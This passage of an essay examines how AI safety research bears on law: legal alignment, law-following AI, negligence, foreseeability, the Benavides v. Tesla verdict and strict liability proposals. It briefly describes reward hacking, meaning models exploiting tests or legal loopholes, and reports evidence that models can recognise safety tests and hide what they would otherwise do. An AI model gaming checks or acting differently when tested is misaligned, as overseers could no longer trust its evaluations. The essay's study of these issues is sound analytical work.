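Much of the contact is informal. In the acknowledgements of his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan thanks dozens of people for suggestions and conversations. They include Paul Christiano, who helped write the 2016 problem list; Dan Hendrycks, who led the 2021 one; Chris Painter of METR; and tort scholars such as John Goldberg and Ben Zipursky.

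An acknowledgement shows only that people talked. The article itself is better evidence of what came of those conversations. Before Ramakrishnan compares liability rules, he spends about sixteen pages on how companies train, improve and release foundation models and use them internally. He notes that earlier legal scholarship mostly dealt with narrow models, such as those in self-driving cars and medical devices.

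At some events, lawyers and engineers work on the same team. In October 2025, a group called AI-Plans organised the AI Safety Law-a-thon in London and online, and asked lawyers and technical researchers to prepare a risk assessment for a legal claim against a large AI developer. The imagined client was a software company that had built a product on the developer's model. To address the problem of causation in AI supply chains, the technical participants had to show how a failure could begin in the model itself, where the client could not reasonably have detected it. They also had to tell the lawyers which documents to demand, such as the logs of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). More than 45 lawyers signed up early on, while the organisers were still looking for at least 40 technical researchers.

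Other meetings are academic. ICML 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences, had a workshop on technical AI governance, which is technical work on problems that regulators face, such as how to check a developer's claims about a model. In August 2025, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) brought more than 40 scholars of law, computer science and related subjects to Cambridge to discuss law-following AI. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the discussions, many of which were critical of the idea.

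Institutes also give people jobs in which they can work on both subjects for years. Cullen O'Keefe, for example, is LawAI's director of research and an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Center for AI Safety, a technical organisation, offered computing power to legal scholars who needed it for research. The 2024 agenda pointed scholars to a new Center for Law & AI Risk, where they could present drafts.

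Evaluators have a more direct route to officials. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government it advises, so its testers don't need to publish an article to reach ministers. Two advisers to the law-a-thon had worked with European officials. Ze Shen Chin, who co-leads the AI Standards Lab, contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the legal scholar Chiara Gallese sat on four working groups of the EU AI Office.

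### Using law to design AI systems

In all these cases, technical knowledge mainly helps lawyers. Some researchers want to use legal knowledge to help engineers. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "legal alignment". Its 17 authors include law professors, computer scientists and philosophers. One of them, Stephen Casper, was also a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

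Regulation governs the people and companies that make or use AI, while legal alignment concerns how the system itself behaves. Legal alignment would be useful even without new legislation. Kolt and colleagues start from the problem that developers write their own rules for their models, often in private, and that these rules conflict. A developer may instruct a model to be helpful, honest and harmless but give it little guidance on what to do when it cannot be all three. Courts have dealt with conflicting principles for centuries, and in a democracy the public has some say in what those principles are.

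Kolt and colleagues describe three directions for research.

To use legal rules as a target, engineers would design a system to follow the rules that would apply if it were a human being. A system that writes advertisements would avoid fraudulent claims, and one that builds websites would respect copyright, whether or not those laws formally apply to software. The engineers would first have to choose a jurisdiction. If a company in California runs an agent on a server in Ireland for a customer in Brazil, the engineers would have at least three sets of laws to choose from. They would also have to decide which areas of law matter and how certain they need to be that the system complies.

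A principle such as "uphold fairness" settles few cases by itself. Judges apply vague texts to new facts using techniques such as comparison with earlier decisions and canons of construction, which are conventions for reading statutes. Researchers have begun to try these canons on the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. They have also tried giving models collections of past decisions to reason from.

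Technical researchers can use legal institutions as a blueprint. Agency law, for example, governs people who act for others. It limits an agent's authority, sometimes requires the agent to ask for clarification, and determines when the agent may pass work to a sub-agent. The cleaning robot's makers could not list every dangerous room, but they could have used similar rules to limit it to certain floors and make it ask before taking water anywhere else. This would not solve scalable oversight, since somebody would still have to answer the robot's questions, but lawyers have a lot of experience deciding which questions an agent should have to ask.

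Developers already use some law. OpenAI's published specification requires its models to comply with applicable laws, and Anthropic took some early principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and from Apple's terms of service. But most legal tests of AI systems, such as bar exams and tests of contract interpretation, measure what a model knows. A model that can explain the law of fraud may still write a fraudulent advertisement. According to Kolt and colleagues, few evaluations measure whether an agent stays within the law while doing other tasks.

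Such evaluations would be vulnerable to reward hacking, a problem that also appears on the technical lists. If developers train a system to score well on a test of legality, it may learn to break the law in ways that the test does not detect, or to find loopholes. Kolt and colleagues reply that lawyers exploit loopholes for their clients every day. But a lawyer who finds a loophole uses it for only a few clients, and legislators may have years to close it. If a widely used model finds one, every copy can use it at once.

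Even perfect compliance with the law would not be enough, because the law permits a great deal of bad behaviour and sometimes requires worse, as the laws on slavery did. Kolt and colleagues therefore treat legality as a minimum, and say that a well-aligned system would have to refuse to carry out laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are surely right, but this means legal alignment still needs the moral judgments it was supposed to make less controversial. Somebody has to decide which laws are too unjust to follow, and for now that will probably be the developer.

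### Law-following AI and the problem of legal duties

The most developed proposal of this kind began on a technical forum. In 2022, O'Keefe collected a series of posts there as *Law-Following AI*, noting that he was not writing on behalf of OpenAI. A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1* objected that a system that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. O'Keefe answered that he was asking for obedience to a defined set of rules, not to every law. He also expected that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it and pursued their own objectives.

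O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in a long law review article, *Law-Following AI*. They argue that in high-stakes settings AI agents should refuse to break important laws, even when the people they work for order them to. They have in mind agents that can do anything at a computer as competently as a human expert, and they did not think such agents existed yet.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, are mainly concerned with government use of AI agents. A human official may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent that simply does what it is told has neither motive. The threat of a lawsuit is also weaker in government, because immunity doctrines often protect officials and the state. They therefore want somebody to verify that agents will obey the law before the government gives them any power.

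Part of the objection that Russell and colleagues raised in 2015 no longer applies. Current language models can read statutes in English and reason about them with some reliability, so nobody has to translate the statutes into code. An agent could also look up recent changes to the law and consult a human lawyer in a hard case. It is less clear whether models share the background values that legislators assume their readers have.

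Designing AI agents to obey the law also raises a legal difficulty, because the law places duties on persons and an AI system is not a person. Companies have duties, but they act through human beings, who are themselves subject to the law. Animals act on their own but cannot break the law. A New York appeals court wrote in 2014 that chimpanzees, unlike human beings, cannot bear legal duties. If the same is true of AI agents, it makes no sense to design them to "obey" laws that do not apply to them.

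Kolt and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking engineers to treat the system as if the law applied to it. O'Keefe and colleagues would change the law instead. They note that young children and people in a coma have legal protection but owe few or no duties. They reason that an entity should also be able to have duties without rights, and they call such an entity a "legal actor". An AI agent would become one if the law treated the agent's actions as its own and imposed duties on it. A court could then ask whether the agent had broken the law without deciding whether it has any rights.

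O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge the ugly historical precedent of enslaved people, who had duties but no rights, and say they do not offer slavery as a model. They also repeat law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that once AI agents are important enough to have duties, people may be tempted to give them rights as well.

One objection is that an AI system is a tool, and people don't blame a knife for a stabbing. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. This is a good argument about a knife that always recognises a murder, but a real agent will sometimes fail to recognise a crime. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that developers may find it hard to make advanced agents follow the law reliably.

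Critics also worry that blaming the AI system lets its makers escape responsibility. O'Keefe and colleagues think the reverse is more likely, because if the law imposes no duties on AI agents, a company can shed an employee's legal duties by replacing the employee with an agent. They want developers and users to have their own duty to make sure their agents follow the law. Most of the proposal's practical effect comes from this second duty, since an AI agent has no savings from which to pay damages and does not fear prison. A duty on the agent alone would give nobody much reason to change anything.

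The objection about mental states is harder, because many legal duties depend on what somebody intended or knew. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft of American criminal law, generally requires that a defendant acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. It is disputed whether an AI system can do so except figuratively. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention is largely a disposition to pursue some end and avoid what would frustrate it, and that developers train such dispositions into their models. They add that courts can seldom observe a human defendant's mind either and so infer mental states from behaviour. Courts also attribute intentions to companies, although philosophers have doubts about that.

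This reply is convincing in a clear case, such as an agent that plans a fraud over twenty steps and hides its records. It is less convincing when the same model gives different explanations on different runs. An engineer might describe this behaviour with a probability, but criminal law has no category for an agent that meant to commit fraud in 30% of runs.

Even if lawyers accept that an AI system can be a legal actor, engineers still have to build one that behaves like it. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, treats these as separate problems, first looking for existing legal analogues, including one in Spanish law, and then asking whether law alignment is technically feasible. The technical problem seems more serious. Kolt and colleagues mention evidence that current models can sometimes recognise a safety test and conceal what they would otherwise do. An inspector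 who sees an agent obey the law in a test therefore cannot assume that it will do so elsewhere.

It is also possible to build an agent that is too obedient. Legislators write many laws on the assumption that the police will enforce them only some of the time. A self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit will not do so even to get a dying passenger to hospital. Participants at the Cambridge workshop doubted that AI agents should follow every law perfectly, and asked how strictly an agent should obey and whether it should read a statute for its literal wording or its purpose. A developer has to decide in advance how the agent will answer such questions, whereas a human official can leave them open until a case comes up. The developer's decision will also apply to every copy of the agent.

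### What makes cooperation difficult

Technical and policy researchers use some of the same words differently, such as "agent". In reinforcement learning, an agent need not act on anyone's behalf. In American agency law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act for another, and it is not clear that software has agreed to do so. Philosophers use the word in a third sense, which usually involves intention. O'Keefe and colleagues complain that much of the literature conflates these meanings, and they chose the term "legal actor" partly to avoid adding to the confusion.

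The word "reasonable" causes a different problem, because judges and juries use it to weigh several considerations at once, whereas machine learning researchers usually want a single score. Some researchers have tried to connect the two approaches by asking language models whether a given precaution was reasonable and comparing the answers with those of human jurors. O'Keefe and colleagues report in the workshop proceedings that in one such comparison, jurors cared much more about how common a precaution was than about its cost and effectiveness. The models did the same, although most legal scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more. A law professor might therefore say that the models had learned a mistake, even though an engineer could count their agreement with jurors as a success.

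The standards of evidence also differ. Engineers usually measure how often something happens over many trials, while a court has to decide what happened to one claimant on one occasion. One proposal discussed in Cambridge would bring the law closer to the engineers' approach by treating an AI system's behaviour as unreasonable if the system causes injury more often than human and AI actors overall do in the same activity. Suppose that all cars together injure five people per ten million miles, and one company's driverless cars injure eight. The company would fail the test, and engineers could supply the figures, but they would not show whether better software would have prevented the crash that hurt a particular claimant.

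Benchmarks can also make models' legal ability look better established than it is. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, and by the spring of 2025 OpenAI's o3 had earned several A+ grades. Unlike exams, which have a marking scheme, briefs and contracts often have no agreed measure of quality, and according to the workshop proceedings, even large law firms file briefs with errors. Judges often leave part of their reasoning out of their published opinions, so a model that learns from those opinions cannot learn how the judges really decided.

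Researchers outside the AI companies also lack access. Testing whether more case law in the training data makes a model more law-abiding requires changing that data, which only a few people, mainly the developers' employees, can do for the most capable proprietary models. Kolt and colleagues write that outsiders often cannot see in detail what instructions a company gives its released model. They want a right to inspect those instructions, with trade secrets removed if necessary. Until then, legal scholars will mostly study models they can observe but not alter, and will depend on the companies for the rest.

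Funding is a related concern. Kolt and colleagues were supported by the Israel Science Foundation and by two philanthropic funders that also pay for technical AI safety research, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving. The Cambridge workshop had help from ARIA, a British government research agency. None of these organisations is an AI company, which helps scholars who may want to criticise one. But if lawyers and engineers depend on the same few funders, they may have less reason to question each other's assumptions.

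### Effects on legislation

Technical and policy researchers co-author articles and publish lists of participants, so their cooperation is easy to document, but showing that it has changed the law is much harder.

Law-following AI is a good test of how technical and policy researchers work together. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, defined some critical harms by reference to conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it. New York's RAISE Act had the same wording as introduced in March 2025, and an Illinois bill had something similar. A Rhode Island bill would have made some developers strictly liable when a model did something that would be negligent, tortious or criminal if an adult of sound mind did it. California's SB 53, which became law, mentions the risk that a model will act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion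 or theft if a human did it.

The provisions closely resemble the researchers' proposals, but this does not prove that the researchers influenced them. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the earlier bills as a trend that supports their idea, but do not claim to have caused it. SB 1047 came before their article but after O'Keefe's forum posts. Legislators may simply have found the criminal law a convenient way to describe harmful behaviour by a machine. The provisions also do less than O'Keefe and colleagues want. They use the comparison with a human to define a risk or harm for which the developer is responsible, but do not impose a duty on the AI system.

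Chin contributed to the EU's code of practice, and Gallese took part in the AI Office's working groups, so both had a chance to affect the text. Showing that they did would require comparing drafts and finding a provision that changed because of what they said.

Some evidence suggests that a lack of political will, rather than a lack of research, now holds the law back. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Ramakrishnan calls regulation of frontier AI before release "anemic" and wants the government or neutral experts to check that developers investigate and reduce their risks. The United States has no federal statute comparable to the EU AI Act. The veto of SB 1047 is weaker evidence, since a governor can reject a bill because he wants a better one.

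More research on basic precautions may not make much difference until legislators or companies act on what researchers already know. The more ambitious proposals still need research. For example, a legislature could easily draft a requirement that AI agents follow the law, but it could not yet tell an inspector how to check whether an agent meets it.

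## How known failure modes bear on negligence

Injured people who sue an AI developer for negligence can already use published technical research. But research showing that trained systems often fail in a certain way does not prove that a particular company was careless, so the claimant has to connect the research to the company's conduct. Much of the argument will be about foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm.

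Courts consider foreseeability at several points in a negligence case. Sunayana Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) discusses it mainly under causation, where it spares defendants from liability for freak consequences. It can also help to create a duty. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a particular woman, and later did so. The court held that a therapist could owe the victim a duty of protection, although she was not a patient. Foreseeability also affects breach, because nobody can reasonably guard against a danger they have no reason to expect.

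### From a published failure to a breach of duty

Suppose the tenant whose servers the cleaning robot ruined sues the robot's maker. The tenant's lawyers would probably start with the research literature. Amodei and colleagues warned about the bucket in 2016, so an expert witness could testify that the field knew of the danger before the maker designed its product. The date matters because research published after the accident cannot show what the maker should have known beforehand.

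The tenant's case improves if someone has also published a test for the problem, such as a set of simulated buildings in which a robot loses points for taking liquids near electrical equipment. The maker could then have found out whether its own robot had the problem and what the testing would cost. Without a published test, the maker can argue that it knew of the danger in theory but had no practical way to check for it.

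The lawyers would next demand the maker's internal records to see whether the maker ran the test. If the robot failed the test and the maker sold it anyway, the tenant has very strong evidence of carelessness. If the maker never ran the test, the tenant must show that a reasonable maker would have done so. To prove causation, the tenant must also show that the test would have exposed the fault and led to a repair that kept the water out. If the robot passed, the maker has a good defense, unless the simulated buildings were nothing like the real one.

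This gives companies a reason not to test their systems, since a claimant can use the record of a failed test against them. Rane calls this wilful blindness. Negligence law discourages it to some extent, because failing to look for a well-known danger can itself be a breach. But a claimant will usually find it easier to prove that a company ignored a bad result than that it should have run a test.

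A judge also has to admit the expert's evidence before a jury can hear it. In a motion after the trial discussed below, Tesla (2025) cites *Hughes v. Kia Motors*, in which a court excluded an expert's opinion on the cause of a crash because he had not explained how he tested his hypothesis. An expert who has run a published test on the defendant's model can explain the method and let the other side repeat it. Running the test may require the exact version of the model that caused the harm, which often only the developer has.

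Courts have some freedom in deciding whether an injury was foreseeable, even when the evidence is good. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "nebulous and pliable" because judges sometimes describe an injury as unforeseeable when they mean that it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect public warnings by AI experts and the companies' own acknowledgements to make it harder for developers to claim surprise.

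### The five technical problems in court

The table below applies the same reasoning to the five problems on the 2016 list. It is the author's analysis, not settled law. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues knew of little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models.

| Technical problem | Legal question | Evidence that would answer it | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Should the developer have expected damage of this kind, even if it could not list every object at risk? | Hazard reviews of the places where customers use the system; reports of earlier damage | Nobody can list everything, and the customer knew the building better |
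| Reward hacking | Should the developer have known that good scores might hide bad behaviour? | Training logs; cheating that testers found, and what the developer did about it | The developer fixed every exploit it found, and this one was new |
| Scalable oversight | How much human checking was reasonable, given its cost and the danger? | The share of actions that people reviewed, their error rate, and the price of reviewing more | More checking would have made the system too expensive to use |
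| Safe exploration | Was it reasonable to let the system learn where its mistakes could hurt other people? | Whether a simulator or closed site was available; limits on what the system could try | Simulators miss real conditions, and a person was supervising |
| Distributional shift | Should the developer have expected people to use the system in conditions it had not met in training? | Comparisons of training data with actual use; test results, warnings and technical limits | The manual ruled out this use, and the customer ignored it |

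Whether a developer can defend a negligence claim by arguing that reward hacking was unforeseeable depends on how the court describes the event. The particular exploit may well be new, but researchers have described the general behaviour since at least 2016. A court will probably find for the developer if it asks whether that exploit was foreseeable, but may not if it asks whether some form of reward hacking was.

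### The cost of a precaution

The best-known way to weigh the cost of a precaution against a danger comes from Judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss if it happens. The precaution is due when

B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a danger without removing it. In that case, P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

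Imagine a developer that could spend $2 million on a test programme before it releases a model. Without the programme, the model has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million loss. With it, the chance is 0.4%. (The numbers are invented.)

expected loss without the programme = 1% × $500 million = $5 million

expected loss with the programme = 0.4% × $500 million = $2 million

The programme saves $3 million in expectation and costs $2 million, so a developer that skips it has not taken reasonable care. But if it lowers the chance only to 0.7%, it saves $1.5 million, and the developer may skip it. The programme breaks even at a reduction of 0.4 percentage points, so liability for $500 million could depend on whether the reduction was 0.3 points or 0.6, and honest experts could easily disagree about that.

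The company's accounts will usually show roughly what the precaution would have cost (B), and after an accident the court can estimate the size of the loss (L) from the damage. Technical research can rarely supply P, the chance of a serious loss in actual use. Making a model misbehave shows only that the failure is possible, and a benchmark measures only how often it happens on the benchmark's tasks.

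Showing that failures are very rare also takes an enormous number of tests. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a model fails on fewer than 0.4% of tasks therefore takes about 750 tests without a failure, which is feasible for a developer. But if the model will carry out ten million tasks a year, a 1% chance of a disastrous failure during the year corresponds to about one failure per billion tasks. Showing that the rate is no higher than that takes about three billion tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

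A claimant can avoid much of this difficulty by identifying a cheap precaution that the developer failed to take. If a $20,000 software lock would have kept the model away from the equipment it damaged, the lock would pay for itself by lowering the chance of the loss by only 0.004 percentage points. Nobody needs to know P precisely to see that the developer should have installed it. Researchers who invent cheap safeguards may therefore help claimants more than those who try to measure very small risks.

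Using the same lock can also excuse the developer from running the more expensive test programme. Suppose the lock lowers the chance of the loss from 1% to 0.6%, and adding the test programme would lower it further to 0.4%. The programme would reduce the expected loss by only $1 million, which is half of what it costs.

### Industry custom and safety standards

Juries seldom do such calculations. The comparison discussed in Cambridge suggests that they may care more about how common a precaution is, so lawyers spend a lot of time on what other companies do.

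Industry custom helps claimants more than defendants, because a defendant who followed it can still be in breach. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions. Two tugs without working radio receivers missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap, available device.

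A safety standard also means the jury doesn't have to estimate P, the probability of an accident. If engineers have agreed that every robot of a certain type needs a sealed tank, they have in effect judged that the tank is worth its cost. The claimant can then point to the standard instead of proving P.

Frontier AI has only a few developers, and their practices are new. Van der Merwe and colleagues noted in 2024 that several companies had begun to test for dangerous capabilities and that best practices were emerging. A developer that skips a test nearly all the others run will have trouble defending itself against a negligence claim. If no developer runs the test, the claimant has to argue, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the whole industry was careless. The 2026 Singapore Consensus's discussion of neglected safety methods would help with that argument, but the claimant would still have to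 name the method that would have prevented the accident.

Relying on custom has another weakness when competitors are in a hurry. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that one company's irresponsible practices may weaken the others' incentives to be careful. If they all take fewer precautions, each will still look reasonable when judged by custom.

### Rane's foreseeability paradox

Rane's paradox is that the people who encounter AI systems cannot predict the systems' harmful behaviour, while the companies that could learn to predict it have the least reason to try.

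People predict one another by imagining what the other person thinks and wants, which works fairly well because they have similar bodies and share much experience. They do the same with machines that use fluent language. Rane notes that users were already confiding in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s. But a model can reach a sensible-looking answer in a way that no person would. In one of her examples, an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves had learned to recognise snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. In another, Anthropic's model Claude was running an office vending machine and stocked it with tungsten cubes.

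Training can make a language model's flaws harder to notice. Developers often train models on the ratings of human reviewers, who mark down obvious falsehoods but may reward plausible ones. A model's explanation of its answer is also an unreliable check, because it may not describe how the model reached that answer.

Developers of closed models are better placed because they have the model, the training data and the computing power, and they know that trained systems can behave strangely. Rane accepts that even they often cannot say why a model did something. Research on the internal workings of models is still far from complete, but developers can test how each model behaves in each intended use.

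She therefore proposes four presumptions. Regulators should assume that people will credit AI systems with human qualities, and that developers will not test thoroughly or share their results without an incentive. Courts should presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that nobody should use AI where its decisions could seriously harm people. Developers and users would then have to show that their own case is different.

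A developer could rebut the presumptions by publishing detailed analyses of how its model behaves and fails, including how it might mislead ordinary users. It could also have independent testers try the model on a representative sample of real uses, and let trusted outsiders check the data and code. The model would need a new review before anyone used it for a new purpose. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, for example, the manufacturer would have to describe its tests with real pedestrians instead of just saying that testing had been "sufficient".

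Some of Rane's supporting claims are too strong. She writes that the leading closed developers publish no tests of how their models could go wrong, but Anthropic's system cards contain such results. She also says that the precise cause of the Uber crash remains unclear because nobody knows what the car had learned about jaywalkers. A claimant could still have used the engineers' decision to switch off the emergency brake as evidence of carelessness, without knowing how the model worked internally.

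Her comparison with *res ipsa loquitur* is also weak. This doctrine lets a jury infer negligence from the accident itself, for instance when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, but it normally applies only to kinds of accident that do not happen unless somebody has been careless. The technical literature suggests that trained models sometimes misbehave even when their developers have been careful, so strange behaviour alone does not justify inferring negligence.

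It is harder to say whether a general warning that models behave unexpectedly makes a particular harm foreseeable. Rane wants courts to treat AI behaviour as "foreseeably unforeseeable". If that were enough, every harm from an AI system would be foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability. The result would be close to strict liability, at least on this point. If the claimant instead had to show that the developer could foresee the exact malfunction, hardly any harm would be foreseeable.

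Rane's example suggests a position between these extremes. The car may have hit the woman because it had never learned that people cross roads away from crossings, or because it had learned this but its training data contained no jaywalkers with red hair. A developer should anticipate jaywalkers, but can hardly be expected to foresee a failure specific to red hair. However, courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not every detail of how it happened. A developer should foresee that a car could hit a pedestrian in an unusual place, whatever the fault in the training data.

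The claimant still has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. A general warning about self-driving cars only supports general precautions, such as starting on quiet roads, keeping a trained person at the brake and stopping the cars when one of them does something inexplicable. To show that the developer should have done something more specific, like collecting photographs of red-headed jaywalkers, the claimant needs a more specific finding, such as a published failure mode with a test for it.

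If a general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes shows that its developer foresaw the harm, the developer can answer that the user saw the warning and foresaw it too. Rane's presumption about human misjudgement is a good reply. But she would also let a company shift some responsibility by disclosing its test results or marking its cars as self-driving. That seems less fair to pedestrians, who cannot do much with a label and are unlikely to have read a technical report. Disclosure is good evidence that a company looked for dangers, but it does not show that anybody else could have avoided them.

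The presumption against using AI where it could seriously harm people could also delay a self-driving car that would kill fewer people than human drivers do.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, requires the driver to watch the road.

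On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour, where the limit was 45. His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

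The claims were for design defect and failure to warn, not ordinary negligence, but much of the evidence would have been the same.

The plaintiffs said Autopilot should not have worked on that road. Tesla's instructions limited it to divided highways without crossing traffic, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. They also said Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. The car checked for hands by measuring force on the steering wheel, and some owners got around this with an orange or a water bottle. When a driver ignored its warnings, the car disabled Autopilot, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* reports that McGee had been locked out this way 23 times in three months, once on the drive that ended in the crash.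 One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, but the court left the question to the jury.

Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, should have been paying attention. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had watched the road. Tesla also relied on industry custom, saying that its car met or exceeded industry standards and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

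The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% on Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. Punitive damages of $200 million brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Rane's figure of $329 million also includes McGee's share. The victims were bystanders, which probably mattered a great deal. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing.

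Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can be sure what persuaded this one. Tesla blames the verdict on prejudicial evidence about Elon Musk's statements, other crashes and missing data. Rane writes that Tesla long denied having the data that would show the cause of the crash, until the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert to recover it. Tesla answers that the court rejected the accusation that Tesla had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith.

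The evidence of foreseeability was strong in any case. Tesla had told drivers not to use Autopilot on such roads, so it knew they might. The car had repeatedly registered McGee's inattention, and the National Transportation Safety Board had criticised Tesla's steering-wheel monitoring after the Williston crash. None of this evidence involved strange behaviour by an AI system. Tesla had to foresee that people would trust Autopilot too much, which supports Rane's point about users more than her point about unpredictable models.

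Tesla's supporters make a fair point about incentives. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs demanded the missing features only in a car with Autopilot, so Tesla might have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance at all. It adds that automatic braking for objects outside the lane, which the plaintiffs also wanted, can make a car brake for hazards that do not exist. But a car without Autopilot would not have encouraged McGee to look away, and a longer lockout would not have caused false braking.

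In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs replied in September that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Tesla has settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can reintroduce it, according to Electrek.

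The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case, partly because the system met industry standards. Florida also generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Judge Bloom based the cap on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which permits the $200 million punitive award. Tesla and the Chamber would base it only on Tesla's share, which would reduce the punitive award to about $127.7 million and leave the jury's finding of a defect in place.

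## The choice of liability rule and its effect on safety research

Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, and he does. His parents have the chat logs, but to win a negligence claim they must also show what the developer should have done differently. Most of the evidence for that is in the developer's training records and test results. The parents can demand those documents, but they then need an expert who understands them and is willing to testify. Ramakrishnan calls this the proof-of-breach problem. He expects parents in a case this bad would usually find enough evidence to reach a jury. But the search costs money, which lowers the settlement they can expect, and some families will not sue.

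Weil would hold developers of the most dangerous systems liable whether or not they were careless. Ramakrishnan would keep the negligence rule but let a jury infer carelessness when a model behaves badly enough. The choice matters to technical researchers because a developer that expects its test results to be used against it has a reason to run fewer tests.

### Weil's proposal

A company that releases a risky model keeps the profits, while other people bear much of the risk. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented, without the government having to identify those precautions. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Weil says that even the leading developers don't yet know how to build safe systems. He wants a developer to wait six months for better tools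 if it thinks that releasing a model now carries a one in a million chance of human extinction.

Weil thinks negligence law cannot produce this result. A claimant has to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, but some harmful behaviour emerges from training in ways nobody can yet predict or prevent. The claimant must also show that the precaution would have prevented the harm. Under strict liability, the claimant would only have to show that the model caused the harm.

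Strict liability would apply to activities that a court or legislature considers abnormally dangerous. If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it, a court would consider separately whether each company's step was abnormally dangerous, and would apply ordinary negligence to the steps that were not.

Strict liability does not help much when the harm is larger than anybody can pay for. Weil says that insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, says American regulators value a life at $10 million, so such a policy would cover about a thousand deaths. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages when a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been much worse. The court would add the expected cost of the worse outcomes to the award.

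In his example, a system has one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, and counting only the eight billion people now alive, the expected losses are:

1/10,000 × 1 million deaths × $10 million = $1 billion

1/1,000,000 × 8 billion deaths × $10 million = $80 billion

Courts would spread the $81 billion over the smaller cases that reach them, assigning more of it to cases where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large harm.

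Nearly all of the total comes from the estimate for extinction. If an expert witness put the chance of extinction at one in 100 million, the $80 billion would shrink to $0.8 billion. Weil expects the two sides' experts to disagree, but thinks juries need not be accurate in every case as long as they do not consistently err in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect. This is reasonable if the errors can average out over many cases, but an award this large might bankrupt a developer the first time it loses.

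Courts could not make such awards today, because punitive damages require malice or recklessness and the US Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensatory damages. Weil thinks a legislature is more likely than a court to make the change. He also wants legislatures to require liability insurance, so that a developer must satisfy an insurer before training or releasing a dangerous model.

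### Benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay all the costs of their models, although they receive only part of the benefits.

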